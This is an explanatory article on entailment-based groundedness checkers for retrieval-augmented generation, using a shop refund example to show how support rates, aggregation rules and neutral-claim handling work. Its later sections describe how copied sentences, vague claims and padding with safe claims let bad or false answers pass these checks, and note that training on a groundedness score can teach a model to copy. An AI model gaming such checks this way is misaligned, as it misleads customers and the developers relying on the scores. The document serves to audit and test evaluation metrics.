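# How answers pass entailment-based groundedness checks without being good answers, and how to test for it

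## What a groundedness checker computes and what it leaves out

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks relevant passages from a document collection, such as a company's help pages, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, gives the usual reason for doing this: the model then relies less on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong.

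Models given good retrieved passages still sometimes add unsupported details, mix up facts or contradict the source. A *groundedness checker* is a procedure for catching these errors. It takes an answer and the retrieved passages and outputs a score for how far the passages support the answer. ("Faithfulness" and "factual consistency" are other names for roughly the same quantity.) Developers use the scores to compare systems and to filter out bad answers.

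Many checkers are based on *entailment*. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. This is a sensible requirement for an answer, but people asking questions want much more than that, so many bad answers pass.

Entailment-based groundedness checkers use a method from an older research task, *natural language inference* (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns the pair one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" that the two cannot both be true, and "neutral" that the premise neither implies the hypothesis nor rules it out. In a groundedness checker, the retrieved passage is the premise and a statement from the answer is the hypothesis.

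### The refund example

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks for a refund on an item they have opened. The search component returns one passage: "Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days. Opened items can be exchanged but are not refunded." Here are four possible answers, with the labels a careful human would give them.

| Answer | Label by hand | Share of claims entailed | Use to this customer |
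|---|---|---|---|
| Good: "No. We don't refund opened items, but you can exchange yours." | entailment, entailment | 2/2 | Settles the question and offers a way out |
| False: "Yes. We refund opened items within 14 days." | contradiction | 0/1 | Promises money that the shop will refuse |
| Copied: "Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days." | entailment | 1/1 | Hints at a refund that the shop will refuse |
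| Generic: "Whether we refund an item depends on its condition." | entailment | 1/1 | None |

An ideal scorer, one that never makes a mistake about entailment, gives three of the four answers full marks. The copied sentence is arguably the worst of the three. It is true and appears word for word in the passage, but a customer who asked "can I have my money back?" may well take it for a yes.

### One answer through the checker, step by step

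The checker first splits the good answer into *claims*, statements that it can check separately. Here the claims are "The shop does not refund opened items" and "The customer can exchange the item." Some checkers use whole sentences as claims, and others have a language model rewrite the answer as a list of short facts.

The passage doesn't mention this customer, and the fact that the box is open appears only in the question. Read strictly, the passage alone leaves "The customer can exchange the item" neutral, so the good answer's score drops to one half while the copied sentence keeps its perfect score. The hand labels in the table assume the box is open. A checker can do the same by adding the question to the premise, as Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) do for question answering in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, or by rewriting the claim so that it stands alone ("Customers can exchange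 opened items").

Next the checker pairs every claim with every piece of evidence. The *scorer*, the model inside the checker that judges one pair at a time, returns a number for each pair. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small scorer built for this job, gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking one such biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 scorer calls. The number of calls is the main reason people care about small scorers.

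For each claim the checker then keeps the highest entailment score over all the evidence, on the reasoning that one supporting passage is enough. A threshold turns that score into a yes or a no, and the share of yeses is the *support rate*:

$$\text{support rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j}\, s(p_j, c_i) > \tau\Big]$$

Here $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the claims, the $p_j$ are the passages, $s(p_j,c_i)$ is the scorer's entailment score for the pair, $\tau$ is the threshold, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. *MiniCheck* sets $\tau$ to 0.5 by default, while *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a checker for biomedical RAG, tunes it on development data.

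A second threshold usually decides whether the answer as a whole passes, and it can let a wrong answer through. In an example from the documentation of *Faithfulness*, a metric in the RAG evaluation library Ragas, the answer is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879", but the context gives 14 March. The context supports one of the answer's two claims, so the score is 0.5. That is also the default pass mark for the *Faithfulness* metric in another library, DeepEval, so an answer with the right country and the wrong birthday would pass there.

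### The mean and the minimum

The support rate is a mean, so supported claims can offset unsupported ones. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source document. The best entailment scores for the three sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.67. (The method averages these raw scores without the claim-level threshold.) Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the mean to 0.985, as it should. But keeping that sentence and adding more like the first two also raises the mean.

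The obvious alternative is to score the answer by its worst claim:

$$\min_i \max_j s(p_j, c_i)$$

For the same summary, that gives 0.04, and padding cannot raise it. DeepEval has a similar option, "strict mode", which is off by default and scores an answer 1 if it is perfect and 0 otherwise.

Some checkers don't use the minimum because one mistaken low score is then enough to fail a sound answer. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with two supported claims fails about 10% of the time and an answer with twenty fails about 64% of the time. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve consistency metrics on eleven datasets, notes that averaging can give a high score to a text with a small inconsistent part, and that taking the minimum would catch more of these texts but also reject more good ones.

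Measurements also favor the mean on ordinary text, by a modest margin. On the benchmark of Laban and colleagues, the mean reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent texts, so guessing gives 50%.) Faujdar and Kadvani compared the two on 2,000 summaries with a different model. The mean ranked faithful above unfaithful summaries more reliably, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.683 against 0.633, where 0.5 is chance. The minimum did slightly better on F1, which combines the share of unfaithful summaries caught with the share of alarms that were right, scoring 0.648 against 0.623. Neither study included answers padded to beat the score, which is the case where the minimum is useful.

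### "Every claim entailed" and "no claim contradicted"

The formula shows whether a checker takes the mean or the minimum. How the checker treats neutral claims matters more and is easier to miss.

A longer version of the good answer reads, "No. We don't refund opened items, but you can exchange yours. Exchanges are free, and a courier will collect the box tomorrow." The passage doesn't mention fees or couriers, so the two new claims are neutral. The answer scores 2/4 if a claim counts only when the passage entails it, and 4/4 if a claim counts unless the passage contradicts it.

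Most of the research literature uses the strict rule. *TRUE* counts both neutral and contradictory examples as inconsistent, and *MiniCheck* maps both labels to "unsupported" in its training data. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a verifier with four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable, non-factual) and gives credit only for "supported". Ragas defines a response as faithful only if the context supports every claim in it.

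DeepEval uses the weak rule. Its documentation defines a claim as truthful "if it does not contradict any facts presented in the retrieval_context". DeepEvalEx is a version of the same tool for another programming language. According to the description of its *Faithfulness Metric*, each claim gets a verdict of "yes", "no" or "idk" (if the context doesn't mention it), and the score is the fraction of verdicts that are "yes" or "idk".

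The FAQ on the same DeepEval page, however, gives the strict rule, under which a true statement counts as unfaithful if it is absent from the retrieved text. An optional setting that withholds credit from ambiguous claims is off by default. In another mode, a model called Jev scores the whole answer from three questions, and whether the context supports every claim counts twice as much as whether anything contradicts the context. The definition of faithfulness therefore depends on the configuration. Testing such a tool with one neutral claim is a better way to audit it than relying on the documentation.

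The weak rule makes some sense for conversation, where answers contain greetings, opinions and remarks about the speaker that no passage will entail. *TRUE* examined 62 dialogue responses and traced errors on 10 of them to personal statements of this kind. But RAG developers worry about a model inventing something like a free courier, and an invention on a point where the passages are silent is neutral by definition, so the weak rule is too permissive for RAG.

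The scoring prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for evaluating question answering on company documents, gives half a point for partial support and full credit for common knowledge and trivially true statements, which favors the generic answer in the refund example. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats supported, refuted and ungrounded claims as separate outcomes. Once the labels exist, reporting all three counts takes no extra work, and readers can still calculate either score from them.

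### How entailment models became scorers

Researchers used NLI models this way before RAG products existed. They first applied them to summarisation, where the "passage" is the article and the "answer" is its summary. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues tested a standard NLI model on summary sentences that they had labelled themselves. It scored 51.5% on class-balanced accuracy, barely above guessing. To improve on this, they trained a classifier, FactCC, on edited sentences from news articles. They labelled paraphrases as consistent, and sentences with a swapped name, number or pronoun, or an added "not", as inconsistent. FactCC scored 74.2% on the same test.

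When Laban and colleagues tested FactCC on six datasets, it scored 75.9% on its home dataset but only 62.8% on average. They thought people had given up on plain NLI models too quickly. Those models had been trained on pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles. In the three-sentence example above, the model gave the summary an entailment probability of 0.91 when document and summary were entered whole, and detected the unsupported sentence only after they were split. SummaC therefore scores every pair of document and summary sentences. Its simple version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them, while another version learns how to combine the scores. The two versions scored 72.1% and 74.4% over the six datasets.

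Sentence splitting seems to have mostly compensated for weak models. With a model trained on one standard NLI corpus, splitting raised the score of SummaC's simple version from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting. *TRUE* later reported a similar result, in which an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, working on whole texts, almost exactly matched SummaC's simple version (81.5 against 81.4 for area under the curve, on a scale of 100). Splitting still lets the developer see which sentence failed.

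Later scorers moved further from textbook NLI. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, paraphrase and question answering. According to *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), AlignScore splits the source into overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), scores each sentence of the answer against the chunk that best supports it, and averages the scores. *MiniCheck* used fewer, harder examples. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences, each pair supporting a fact in a claim only when read together, and then a document containing them. It then wrote a second version of the document that left out one sentence of a pair, so the claim was no longer supported. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on 14,000 synthetic examples of this and a related kind plus 21,000 from an NLI dataset, matched GPT-4 on a benchmark of ten datasets at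 about a four-hundredth of the cost.

All of these are still in use. In 2026, *RH-RAG* scored long RAG outputs with SummaC and AlignScore, and *Divide-Prompt-Refine* used both along with MiniCheck. Product tools have shifted more towards using language models as judges. *GSAR* (2026) lists its competitors as Ragas, TruLens and FaithJudge, which prompt a language model, and HHEM-2.1, a trained classifier from Vectara. The support rate has remained in use through every change of scorer. Databricks offers the Ragas version as a ready-made component, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same kind of claim count, and Ragas lets users replace its language model with the open version of HHEM-2.1 without changing the formula.

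### Three sources of failure

A groundedness checker can pass a bad answer or fail a good one because of the pipeline around the scorer, the scorer itself, or the definition of what the checker measures. Each cause needs a different fix, so it helps to identify the cause first.

A *pipeline error* comes from the way the checker splits an answer into claims, matches them to passages and combines the results. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that a group can host itself, provides two examples. Its judge compares each claim with one passage at a time, so a correct claim that needs two passages together gets no credit. In an earlier round, the log omitted passages retrieved at some stages, so the judge could not verify anything that came from them. That round showed no difference between the full system and a plain RAG baseline, on two models and in three runs. A difference appeared when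 the same questions were judged with a complete log.

Faujdar and Kadvani's detector was close to chance on summaries, and they found that their own set-up had cut the source documents off at 800 characters, when the median length was 3,458. Scoring the documents in chunks with the same model raised the area under the curve from 0.567 to 0.683, but took about twenty times as many scorer calls. This error and the one in *MuninAI* were found only because somebody looked. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) notes that pipelines like Ragas chain several models whose interactions nobody yet fully understands.

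A *scorer error* is a wrong label on a pair that contains everything needed to label it correctly. *TRUE* gives an example in which the source text describes "philately" as the English version of a French word, and the generated sentence calls "philately" a French word. The study's three best metrics all got it wrong, presumably because nearly every word matches. Scorers react to surface features such as shared words, and the adversarial tests in later sections exploit this. A quick way to separate the two kinds of error is to give the scorer only the claim and the one sentence that settles it. If the label is now correct, the fault was in the pipeline.

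A *gap in the definition* is the problem that remains when the pipeline and scorer both work perfectly, as they did by construction in the refund table. The copied and generic answers pass there because the passage does entail them. A better model won't fix this, because the checker is correctly measuring entailment, which is not the same as answer quality. Completeness is part of what the check leaves out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which checks generated briefings against motor-racing telemetry, points out that the support rate measures only precision, the share of stated claims that hold. It adds recall, the share of relevant facts that the text states, so that a terse answer scores lower for what it omits. This works well when there is a complete record of the facts, which a help desk rarely has.

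The checker also doesn't test whether an answer is true, because it takes the retrieved passages as given. Kryściński and colleagues said from the start that they measured agreement with a source "without guarantee that the information is true". *TRUE* defends this restriction as making the task well defined, which is reasonable. But suppose the shop began refunding opened items last month and the search component still returns the old page. The checker gives the good answer a perfect score even though it is now false, and gives zero to the answer labelled "false" in the table, which is what the customer needed to hear.

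Bad evidence can also harm a verifier during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) added fluent, false sentences to a fact-checking model's training evidence, and its F1 fell by up to a relative 46.9%. The test evidence was clean, so the figure measures harm to the trained verifier. It comes from the worst of twelve configurations, each run only once. Even an undamaged checker that applies the entailment rule perfectly can approve a false answer if the passage it checks against is false.

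## Testing with copied text

The easiest way to get a perfect support rate is to copy a sentence from the retrieved passage. This takes no understanding of the question, and a better scorer only makes it work more reliably.

### Why a copied sentence passes

A passage entails each of its own assertions, so an ideal scorer gives a copied assertion a score of 1. The checker keeps each claim's highest score across passages, so the other passages cannot lower it. An answer made only of copied assertions therefore scores 1 on every claim.

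The stricter settings from the previous section don't catch copied text. If every claim scores 1, the minimum is also 1. No claim is neutral, so the rule for neutral claims has no effect. Adding the question to the premise doesn't help either, because extra premises never remove an entailment.

In the refund example, the copied sentence ("Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days") misleads the customer because she will assume the shop has picked the rule that applies to her. Her item is open, and the answer leaves out the next sentence of the passage, which covers opened items. The checker doesn't test whether a claim answers the question.

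### Sentences cut from their context

There is an exception. *FEQA* (2020), which presents a faithfulness test for summaries, describes extractive summarizers (those that copy sentences from the source) as "largely faithful". "Largely" is the right word, because a passage can contain a string of words without asserting it. Here are three variations on the shop's policy:

| Text of the passage | Words copied into the answer | What the passage supports |
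|---|---|---|
| "Many customers believe that opened items are refunded." | "Opened items are refunded." | Customers believe this |
| "Opened items are refunded if they arrived faulty." | "Opened items are refunded." | Faulty items get a refund |
| "We inspect unopened items on arrival. They are refunded within 14 days." | "They are refunded within 14 days." | Unopened items get a refund |

An ideal scorer given the whole passage rejects the first two answers. The result for the third depends on how the checker handles pronouns. If it rewrites claims to stand alone and uses the customer's question to work out what "they" refers to, the claim becomes "Opened items are refunded within 14 days", which the passage doesn't support. If it leaves the pronoun alone, the claim matches the passage word for word and will probably pass.

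Splitting the passage can also let a wrong answer pass. Suppose the help page reads, "Here is a common mistake. Opened items are refunded within 14 days. In fact we only exchange them." SummaC compares individual sentences, so if an answer copies the second one, the premise and hypothesis will be identical. The pipeline is at fault here, because even an ideal scorer would have to report entailment. AlignScore's chunks of about 350 tokens would usually keep the three sentences together. But the search component may already have split the document, and the condition that limits a rule can then be in a passage that the search didn't return.

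These cases are easy to test. For each kind of cut, a tester can write one copied answer and run it twice, first against the passages as the checker normally receives them and then against the surrounding page. If only the second run rejects the answer, the splitting caused the error. If both runs accept it, a trained scorer may just be reacting to the matching words, so the next step is to give the scorer the relevant two or three sentences by hand.

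### Submitting the top passage as the answer

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tried copying on their benchmark, ALCE. Systems in ALCE answer questions and cite passages of about 100 words for each sentence. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters then checks whether the cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that pass, a support rate restricted to the passages the answer cites. *Citation precision* also penalises irrelevant citations.

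ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. It scores fluency with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of outputs resembles a collection of human-written texts. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the output.

Gao and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, which it wrote from five passages, with two kinds of control answer. One was the whole top-ranked passage, with itself as the citation, and the other was the first two sentences of that passage.

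| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The paper's main results give ChatGPT's citation precision as 72.5, which doesn't change the comparison. Anyone choosing a system on citation scores alone would choose the one that pastes text. That system's score falls about a point short of 100, presumably mostly because of scorer error, since the premise contains every hypothesis verbatim.

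Gao and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of score together catch both shortcuts. They do, but copying the whole passage nearly passes. It scores only 5.3 points below ChatGPT on correctness, so catching it depends on its low fluency score, which Gao and colleagues attribute to unnatural length. Human answers in ASQA average 65 words. A copy trimmed to about that length might do fairly well on both fluency and correctness, but the test included nothing between two sentences and a full passage. MAUVE also needs a collection of outputs, so a developer can't use it to reject a single answer.

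The copied passage scores 35.1 on correctness, the same figure the paper reports for the search component's recall at one passage. The figures match because a copied passage contains an expected answer exactly when the search has found one, so copying scores higher as search improves. When Gao and colleagues used the reference answers to select passages, the best single passage scored 63.8, compared with 44.4 for GPT-4 using twenty ordinary passages. With good enough search, this measure of correctness would favor copying.

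The measure used for ELI5, a set of how and why questions, is harder to pass with copied text. A language model broke each reference answer into three sub-claims, and the NLI model checked whether the system's output entailed them. The top passage, pasted in as the answer, scored 3.0, while ChatGPT scored 12.0. ROUGE-L, an older measure based on word overlap, barely separated the two, at 19.1 and 20.6. Part of the gap in sub-claim scores comes from weaker search on these questions, but explanations also tend to need material from several places, which a single passage rarely contains.

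### Copying on a public leaderboard

Vectara, which makes the HHEM scorer, ranks language models on its *Hallucination Leaderboard* by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. In the leaderboard's November 2023 FAQ, Vectara confirmed that a model that only copied and pasted would score 100%, "as by definition such a model would have no hallucinations". It is good that Vectara was open about this, and the answer is correct except when a copied sentence changes meaning out of context.

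It does limit what readers can conclude from the ranking. A model that copied sentences at random from the source could top the table, although an August 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* describes the results as a good indicator of accuracy in RAG systems. That version also listed each model's answer rate and average summary length alongside its hallucination rate. These columns show which models refuse often or write very little, but not how much a model copies.

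In a newer edition, with more than 7,700 articles, Vectara instructs models to keep summaries to at most 20% of the original article's length. A model that follows this instruction can't paste the whole article, but it could paste the first fifth. Vectara still reports answer rate and average length with the scores.

### Measuring how much an answer copies

Two measures from a 2018 paper by Grusky, Naaman and Artzi would fill this gap. *Coverage* is the share of an answer's words that belong to fragments copied from the source. *Density* gives more weight to long fragments. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, write them as

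$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of words in the answer, $F$ is the set of copied fragments and $|f|$ is the length of a fragment. To find the fragments, a program starts at the answer's first word and looks for the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the passage. It records the run, jumps past it and repeats. A word that doesn't occur in the passage is skipped. Density is then the average, over all the words of the answer, of the length of the fragment each word belongs to, with uncopied words counting as zero.

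Here are the results for the refund example, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The last row is new.

| Answer | Copied fragments | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: "No. We don't refund opened items, but you can exchange yours." | "opened items", "but", "can" | 4/11 = 0.36 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| False: "Yes. We refund opened items within 14 days." | "opened items", "within 14 days" | 5/8 = 0.63 | 13/8 = 1.63 |
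| Copied: "Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days." | the whole sentence | 8/8 = 1 | 64/8 = 8 |
| Generic: "Whether we refund an item depends on its condition." | none | 0 | 0 |
| Stitched: "Opened items are refunded within 14 days." | "opened items", "are refunded within 14 days" | 7/7 = 1 | 29/7 = 4.14 |

The false answer copies more than the good one. Every word in the stitched answer comes from the passage, yet the answer contradicts the passage, so full coverage doesn't guarantee support. Density separates the stitched answer from the copied one, but it also grows with the length of the copied sentence. Dividing density by the number of words in the answer corrects for this, giving the copied sentence a score of 1 and the stitched answer a score of 0.59.

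### Separating better writing from more copying

Copying raises groundedness scores, but it also prevents errors, because a system that rewords less has fewer chances to get something wrong. This makes it hard to tell what a higher score means. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with summarisers in *Faithful or Extractive*. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from a news article's first sentence, systems with higher average coverage (the share of a summary's words that come from the source) got higher average scores from three automatic scorers, one of them an entailment model.

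To build a control for each level of copying, they sorted the training examples by the coverage of the human-written headline, divided them into quarters and trained the same model, BART, separately on each quarter. None of the four models had special training for faithfulness. Three annotators then judged each model's output on 200 articles.

| Trained on | Coverage of output | Judgements of "faithful" |
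|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

The four points form a curve that shows how much faithfulness to expect from copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's distance above or below this curve its *effective faithfulness*. They compared two published methods with the curve. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model finds very hard to predict, because many of them are assumed to be faulty. The other method trains only on words that an error detector called DAE accepts. The values in the control column below are read from straight lines drawn between the four points.

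| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training filtered by DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector by Ladhak and colleagues | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

The two published methods score 3.8 and 3.0 points higher than ordinary BART, but slightly lower than the control. The small differences from the control could easily be noise with 200 articles, and the DAE method did beat the curve on a second dataset of how-to articles. But a developer who compared only the raw scores would have credited both methods with an improvement that more copying could have produced.

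The selector takes the four models' outputs that a retrained FactCC accepts and picks the least copied one. Ladhak and colleagues also made the choice using the human judgements, and got headlines that were 98% faithful at a coverage of only 63.6%. That result overstates how well the method works, because the same judgements were used to choose the headlines and to grade them. But it suggests that a faithful rewording is usually available if there is a way to recognise it.

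### Comparing checkers at equal levels of copying

Ladhak and colleagues compared systems that write text, but their idea also works for comparing checkers. It is needed just as much there, because a checker that only detects copying can look competent.

Suppose a checker is given equal numbers of headlines from the four control models, and it passes everything from the two models that copy most and fails everything from the other two. If the annotators' percentages are treated as shares of headlines, it would accept 54% of the faithful headlines and reject 67% of the unfaithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. FactCC averaged 62.8% in the tests by Laban and colleagues. The data are different, so the comparison is rough, but 60% is high for a procedure that ignores meaning. Within the output of any one model, the same procedure would score exactly 50%.

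So the comparison should happen within bands of similar copying:

1. Collect answers from several systems, and have people label each one as supported or unsupported.
2. Compute coverage, and density divided by length, for every answer.
3. Sort the answers into bands, for example quarters by coverage.
4. Calculate each checker's balanced accuracy within each band, with the same threshold throughout.
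5. Average over the bands, giving every checker the same weights.

If a checker does well on the pooled answers but poorly within the bands, it is mostly measuring copying. The band with the most copying is usually the hardest to test because it contains few unsupported answers. Based on the figures above, 200 headlines from the model that copies most would include only about 22 unfaithful ones.

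Answers written for the purpose can fill the gap. For the refund passage, "Opened items can be exchanged but are not refunded" and the stitched answer both have full coverage, but only the first is supported. "We don't give money back once you've broken the seal" and "You'll get your money back even if you've broken the seal" both have zero coverage, and again only the first is supported. A checker whose verdicts depend on meaning passes only the supported answer in each pair, while one whose verdicts depend on copying passes both answers in the first pair and neither in the second. A few dozen sets of four like this, written from a developer's own documents, would show which kind of checker they have.

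### The case for copying

Long and colleagues argue that RAG systems should copy more, on the grounds that copied answers may contain fewer errors. They started from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which annotators have marked the unsupported words. Six language models answered its 839 questions, and the models that copied more had fewer marked words. Six models is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides copying, so this result is only enough to justify running an experiment.

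In the first of the experiment's two stages, Long and colleagues prompted models to copy in three ways. *CP-Order* selects relevant sentences from the passages and puts them in order. *CP-Link* adds short transitions between the copied sentences. *CP-Refine* uses one prompt to write an answer and another to criticise it, repeating until a copying score is high enough.

With DeepSeek-V3 on RAGTruth, CP-Order scored 92.9 on AlignScore and 75.5 on MiniCheck, compared with 59.6 and 56.4 for an ordinary RAG prompt. These scores are weak evidence that the answers improved, because copied text would score well on both whether or not it answered the question.

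Long and colleagues also had a language model compare answers in pairs for two kinds of hallucination, and turned the results into chess-style ratings. CP-Refine had the highest average rating across three datasets with three of the four models they tested. CP-Link had the lowest average rating of the five methods with Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, well below plain CP-Order. This is probably because a "therefore" or "because" between two copied sentences adds a claim that the passages may not support.

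The second stage trained models to prefer high-copying answers, using preference pairs built from only 365 questions and their passages. The main test was FaithEval, where the passage contradicts common knowledge and the correct choice is whatever the passage states. The trained version of Llama-3-8B got 92.8%, against 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples. Two other models trained this way beat their best competing methods by 12.2 and 24.5 points. These tests have known answers and don't rely on a groundedness scorer, so they are much better evidence than the first stage. Training directly on a groundedness score can also teach a model to copy, which a later section covers.

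Still, 241 of the training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed them from the test, but their model had trained on the same kind of question, while the strongest competitor had trained on a different benchmark, ConFiQA. On ConFiQA, that competitor beat the copying model in all three parts with Llama-3-8B. ParamMute is a fairer comparison because, like the copying model, it had not trained on ConFiQA. The copying model beat it there by 9.2, 5.4 and 5.4 points, a solid gain but smaller than the headline figures.

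Average accuracy on the two harder parts of ConFiQA also rose with accurate, unaltered passages, from 84.5% to 94.4%. So the training seems to make models use the passages they are given, which is most of what a RAG developer wants. But it also makes them repeat a passage that is wrong, as the paper's ethics statement acknowledges. The method assumes that the passages contain the answer, and Long and colleagues list incomplete passages as a limitation.

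Their further claim that copied content is direct evidence of its own faithfulness is too strong. It holds for complete quotations that keep the source's conditions, but not for sentences cut from their context or for the stitched answer.

### Telling a quotation from an evasion

Quotation is the right answer when the exact wording matters, as with a dosage or a contract clause, or when a sentence in the source settles the question. The refund passage has such a sentence: "Opened items can be exchanged but are not refunded." For this customer, it is nearly as good as the hand-written answer, and some customers would trust it more.

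This sentence scores about the same as the misleading one before it on every measure so far. Both have a support rate of 1 and a coverage of 1, and their densities are 9 and 8. Penalising copying would therefore lower the scores of both the good quotation and the bad one. Long and colleagues filter their training answers for relevance by comparing numerical representations of the question and the answer. That filter would remove a quotation about delivery times, but it would probably keep the misleading sentence because, like the question, it is about refunds and returned items.

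Recall of the required content, which ALCE measures for ELI5, works here as the extra measure. Someone lists what a satisfactory answer must tell this customer, which is that she can't have a refund and that she can exchange the item. The entailment check then runs in the opposite direction, with the question and answer as the premise and each required statement as the hypothesis.

| Answer | Support rate | Required statements entailed |
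|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Second sentence of the passage, copied | 1/1 | 2/2 |
| First sentence of the passage, copied | 1/1 | 0/2 |
| Generic answer | 1/1 | 0/2 |

The measure takes some work and makes errors. Gao and colleagues inspected 120 sub-claims that a language model had written from reference answers and found that 112 were relevant and accurate. Their NLI model agreed with human labels on 80% of the pairs of output and sub-claim. That is accurate enough to compare systems over hundreds of questions, but too unreliable for blocking individual answers.

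Live traffic has no reference answers. A workable substitute is to ask a language model twice whether the customer can have a refund, allowing "can't tell" as a reply. The model sees the customer's question both times, first with only the answer and then with the full passages instead. If the answer is the copied second sentence, both replies should be "no". If it is the copied first sentence, the model replies "no" from the passages but "can't tell" from the answer, or even "yes" if it makes the same mistake as the customer. Either mismatch is a reason to reject the answer. If the model replies "can't tell" from the passages, no quotation from them will settle the question, and the system should tell the customer so.

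## Testing with generic, obvious and repeated claims

The generic answer to the refund question ("Whether we refund an item depends on its condition") copies almost nothing from the passage, but it still gets a full score because it claims so little. An answer can consist entirely of claims like this, or it can be padded with them and also contain a false claim.

### Why a weaker claim is safer

Weakening a supported claim leaves it supported, because a passage that entails a claim also entails any weaker claim that the first one entails.

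Weakening an unsupported claim can also make it pass the check. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, so any passage that contradicts the weaker claim also contradicts the stronger one. As a claim gets weaker, a perfect scorer's label can therefore only move from contradiction towards neutral or from neutral towards entailment.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes vagueness in terms of possible worlds. A claim rules out some ways the world might be and leaves the others open. A vaguer claim leaves more of them open, and a refusal to answer leaves them all open. A passage entails a claim if the claim leaves open every world that the passage leaves open, so vaguer claims are easier to entail.

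Here is the false answer from the refund example in three versions, each of which entails the next:

| Claim | Label | Only entailment counts | Anything but contradiction counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refund opened items within 14 days." | contradiction | fails | fails |
| "We give a refund or store credit for opened items." | neutral | fails | passes |
| "We offer customers something for opened items." | entailment | passes | passes |

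The middle version is neutral because the passage rules out a refund but doesn't mention store credit. It would still lead a customer to expect money or credit, so a vague answer can pass the weak rule and be harmful. Under the strict rule, this claim has to become nearly useless before it can pass.

A hedge doesn't always weaken a claim enough. "Opened items may be refunded" still contradicts a policy that they are not.

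Trained scorers won't follow this logic exactly, so such a ladder is an easy way to test them. If the score falls from one version to a weaker one, the scorer has made an error, and the tester can spot it without labelling any versions by hand.

### Diluting a false claim

Suppose the shop's system answers, "We refund opened items within 14 days. You can also exchange yours." One of the two claims is false, so the support rate is 1/2. If the system adds $k$ claims that the passage is certain to entail, the rate becomes

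$$\frac{1+k}{2+k}$$

Three added claims are enough to reach 0.8, for example "The shop has rules about returned items", "Some items qualify for a refund" and "Customers can swap opened items for others". The last one only rewords the exchange claim. The answer still contains the false promise, which is the part the customer is most likely to act on.

For an answer with $n$ claims, $f$ of them unsupported, the unsupported share after padding is $f/(n+k)$. To reach a pass mark $t$, the answer needs

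$$k \ge \frac{f}{1-t} - n$$

An answer with one false claim out of two needs eight added safe claims to reach a pass mark of 0.9, and eighteen to reach 0.95. Only a pass mark of 1 stops padding from making the answer pass.

The minimum rule resists padding, but it also fails more sound answers when the scorer makes mistakes. To compare the two effects, suppose again that the scorer wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and that it also wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, with independent errors. These are the chances that an answer passes:

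| Answer | Mean, pass mark 0.8 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One true claim and one false | 19% | 19% |
| The same, plus three safe claims | 85% | 16% |
| Five true claims | 98% | 77% |

Padding makes an answer much more likely to pass a check that uses the mean claim score, and slightly less likely to pass one that uses the minimum. But the minimum check also fails 23% of sound five-claim answers, compared with 2% for the mean.

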